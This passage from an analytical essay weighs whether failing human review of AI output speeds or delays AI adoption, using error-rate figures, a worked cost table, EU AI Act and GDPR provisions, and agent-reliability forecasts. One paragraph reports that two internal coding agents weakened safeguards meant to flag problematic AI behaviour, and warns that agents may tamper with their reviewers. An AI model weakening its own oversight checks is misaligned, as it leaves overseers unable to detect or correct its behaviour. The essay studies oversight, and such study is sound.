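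Other experts rated roughly 29% of the GPT-5 drafts that lost to the expert's version as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic (a wrong diagnosis, for example). Since at most 61% of drafts lost, up to 18% of all GPT-5's drafts were unfit for use and up to 2% were dangerous. A reviewer who signed without reading would have let those through. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their speed figures leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

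People can also hand the check to software, as many Claude Code users have done by letting a classifier handle approval prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than the testers did, so switching to it may well have made those users safer as well as faster. Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use the classifier ship about 25% more pull requests.

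That comparison does not show that the classifier caused the increase. The first teams to switch it on may have been those with the most to ship or the most experience with agents. A pull request also has to pass review before it benefits anyone. At Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, agents work overnight and hand engineers finished pull requests in the morning. With the classifier, engineers there no longer check each step, but they still check the result. If their review time stays the same, 25% more pull requests leaves 20% less time for each.

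At OpenAI, output per person is growing much faster than that. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much text with AI in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as much. Much of this text is agents' intermediate work, which nobody needs to read. But nobody's reading time has grown 13-fold, so the share of AI output that people read closely has almost certainly fallen.

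Letting AI check AI would remove the limit on speed if it worked well enough. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, such as a search result that contradicted an agent's belief. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but this never led the agents to fix it.

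These figures suggest that agents are poor at noticing their own mistakes, and that there would often have been errors for a separate AI reviewer to find. Wang and colleagues judge that independent reviewers reading the neglected evidence could have caught most of the failures, though they did not test this. The study covers only failures, so the figures exclude every error that agents caught in time, and an AI model did the classifying.

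The agents also must not be able to tamper with the reviewer. EconoTimes describes an October 2026 report in which OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A company that has replaced its human reviewers with such safeguards might not notice for some time that its agents had weakened them.

Faster, looser work could hasten transformative AI most at AI laboratories. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August, and that several teams had stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because agents now did much of that work. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents.

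Weak review may also do less harm in research than in law or medicine. When an agent writes faulty training code, the run often crashes or scores badly, so the researcher finds out without reading the code. The dangerous errors are those that make a bad idea look good, because researchers then build on that idea. Whether looser review speeds up AI research on balance therefore depends on how common these errors are, and nobody has published a count.

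### The cost at which less checking stops paying

A simple example shows how the same drop in checking can bring one milestone closer and push another away. The figures are invented.

Suppose a piece of work takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends two minutes giving instructions and signing off, plus any time spent checking. An error that matters appears in 2% of AI drafts. A ten-minute check catches 80% of these errors, a four-minute check catches half, and signing off without checking catches none. The person works 40 hours a week, each output is worth the hour it would have taken by hand, and work done by hand has no errors. For simplicity, assume repairs take no time.

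| How the person works | Outputs a week | Errors escaped | Net value if an error costs 20 hours | Net value if an error costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 40 | 0 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| AI with a ten-minute check | 200 | 0.8 | 184 hours | 120 hours |
| AI with a four-minute check | 400 | 4 | 320 hours | 0 hours |
| AI with a signature only | 1,200 | 24 | 720 hours | −1,200 hours |

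Dropping the ten-minute check adds 1,000 outputs a week and 23.2 escaped errors. The gain disappears if each error wastes about 43 hours (1,000 ÷ 23.2). If an error wastes 20 hours, the firm is better off without the check, because it gets more AI work and more benefit from it. If an error wastes 100 hours, AI does six times as much work without the check, but the firm loses 1,200 hours a week. Anyone tracking how much work AI does would then see rapid progress, even though the effect on economic growth would be negative.

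The break-even point also depends on whether anyone wants the extra output. If the firm needs only 200 outputs a week, dropping the check saves 33 hours of the person's time and lets through 3.2 more errors, so the break-even point falls from 43 hours per error to about 10. Demand for tax returns is limited, while demand for software or research ideas may be close to unlimited.

Failing review would delay transformative AI only if firms knew that it was failing. In the example, with a ten-minute check that works, AI beats working by hand as long as an error loses the firm less than 200 hours. Now suppose that errors are rare enough for reviewers to become less vigilant, so that the same check catches 30% of them. The firm lets through 2.8 errors a week, and AI with a check beats working by hand only when an error loses the firm less than about 57 hours. Work on which an error loses between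 57 and 200 hours should then go back to people or wait for a better AI.

Many firms won't know this, and many won't bear all the losses from errors that escape review. If an error wastes 100 hours and the firm bears a tenth of that loss, signing everything unread looks worth 960 hours a week to the firm, compared with 192 for careful review, even though it loses 1,200 hours a week for everyone combined.

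Weaker review probably hastens the use of AI where errors cost the firm little, are hard to trace, or mainly harm someone else. It probably delays AI where a firm pays for serious errors and can trace them to their source, as an airline or a hospital often can. Across the whole economy, weaker review is more likely to speed adoption at first, because the time saved shows up before the damage does. A large enough accident could reverse that. All of this is inferred from incentives, and the balance could shift if courts or insurers made firms pay for more of the harm.

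### A reviewer the law requires

Laws can keep a human reviewer in place after the reviewer has stopped catching errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This requirement was due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest. Either way, firms have had little time to show how they will comply.

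The article names automation bias and requires suppliers to enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that suppliers will treat this requirement as a duty to display a notice. Warnings of that kind had little effect in the cockpit and fact-checking experiments.

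The duty also falls partly on the wrong company, because the supplier controls the interface and the instructions, but the organisation using the system controls how many cases each reviewer gets and how tired they are. Article 26 requires that organisation to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that organisations too would have to make their reviewers aware of the bias, as far as they control its causes.

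Enforcement would be hard under either article. One wrong approval doesn't prove that a reviewer relied too heavily on the machine, since careful reviewers also make mistakes. Proving that would require many decisions and a way to know the right answer in each, which often doesn't exist when the question is whether a hiring decision was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts. Those experts could look for signs of inattention in the timing of each approval, such as a reviewer regularly approving a day's work in two minutes.

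Suppliers could also overreact. A system that constantly casts doubt on its own output might satisfy the law but lead reviewers to overturn good decisions, which would harm the organisation and the people affected.

A related rule in EU data protection law, Article 22 of the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), regulators have made clear that a token human review does not satisfy this rule. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. A rule can ensure that someone is able to intervene, but not that they can still tell when they should. The commentary argues that oversight "becomes a signature" once reviewers lack the skill to do the work themselves.

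Requiring a person only to sign off on AI output hardly slows AI down. On the GDPval tasks, adding two minutes for a signature would cut GPT-5's raw speed advantage from 90-fold to about 62-fold, while a full review cuts it to 3.6-fold or less. A legal duty to have a reviewer therefore delays AI mainly when someone enforces the quality of the review. Without enforcement, the duty may even hasten adoption, because it gives organisations a lawful way to use systems that nobody is really checking. The person who signs can still take the blame despite lacking meaningful control, a position for which Naito cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone".

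Nominal review would also make it harder to tell when AI had reached the milestones. Official records would show that a caseworker decided 1,200 benefit claims a week, when in practice the AI had decided all of them. Statistics on who does what work could fail to reflect the change for years.

### Whether AI becomes reliable first

If AI soon becomes reliable enough to use without review, failing review will matter only for a short time. The best public figures on this come from OpenAI, which published them in November 2026 in *Research acceleration*. They estimate how often its coding agents complete research tasks without human intervention:

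| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise isn't a pure measure of how much the agents improved. They could have improved more than the rise suggests if researchers now give them harder work.

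The gains are very fast, but from a low base. More than half of the shorter tasks still failed or needed help. That share isn't the error rate in the escaped-errors formula, because a task that visibly fails doesn't mislead anyone, and an agent that stops to ask for help has done what a reviewer would want. The figures therefore don't measure how often an agent delivers work that looks finished but is wrong.

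Forecasts of when agents will complete 99% of the shorter tasks unaided depend almost entirely on the curve used to extend the trend. Between March and October, the odds of success on these tasks multiplied by about 2.9. If they keep doing that every seven months, agents will reach 99% in about two years and eight months. The failure rate fell by 30% over the same period, and if that decline continues instead, reaching 99% will take more than six and a half years. Both curves fit the two data points perfectly. AI-assisted research could also speed up the trend.

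Even 99% accuracy would not always be enough to justify dropping human checks. In Lijo's main example, in which a missed error wastes ten hours, checking saves time overall unless the error rate is below 0.85%. As AI improves, people can safely stop checking higher-stakes work. If the error rate in the invented example fell from 2% to 0.2%, and checks caught the same share of errors as before, the ten-minute check would save time overall only if a missed error wasted more than about 430 hours, up from 43. A lot of office work would fall below that threshold, but not much surgery would.

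People would still need the 352 clean audits to show that the AI has reached that level. If an audit takes 27% as long as the task itself, as review did in GDPval, auditing 352 three-hour tasks would take about 285 hours. One person could do that in seven weeks, but the company might have released a new model by then. The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR.

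Agents will probably become reliable at some tasks before others. It could become safe to let them monitor a training run long before it is safe to let them write the code that serves a model to millions of people. Review would then matter less for the first task but still limit the second. People also do more than catch errors. In OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and Fortune quotes the company as saying that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". An agent that completed every task it received would still leave those decisions to people, unless they began to rubber-stamp its advice on them too.
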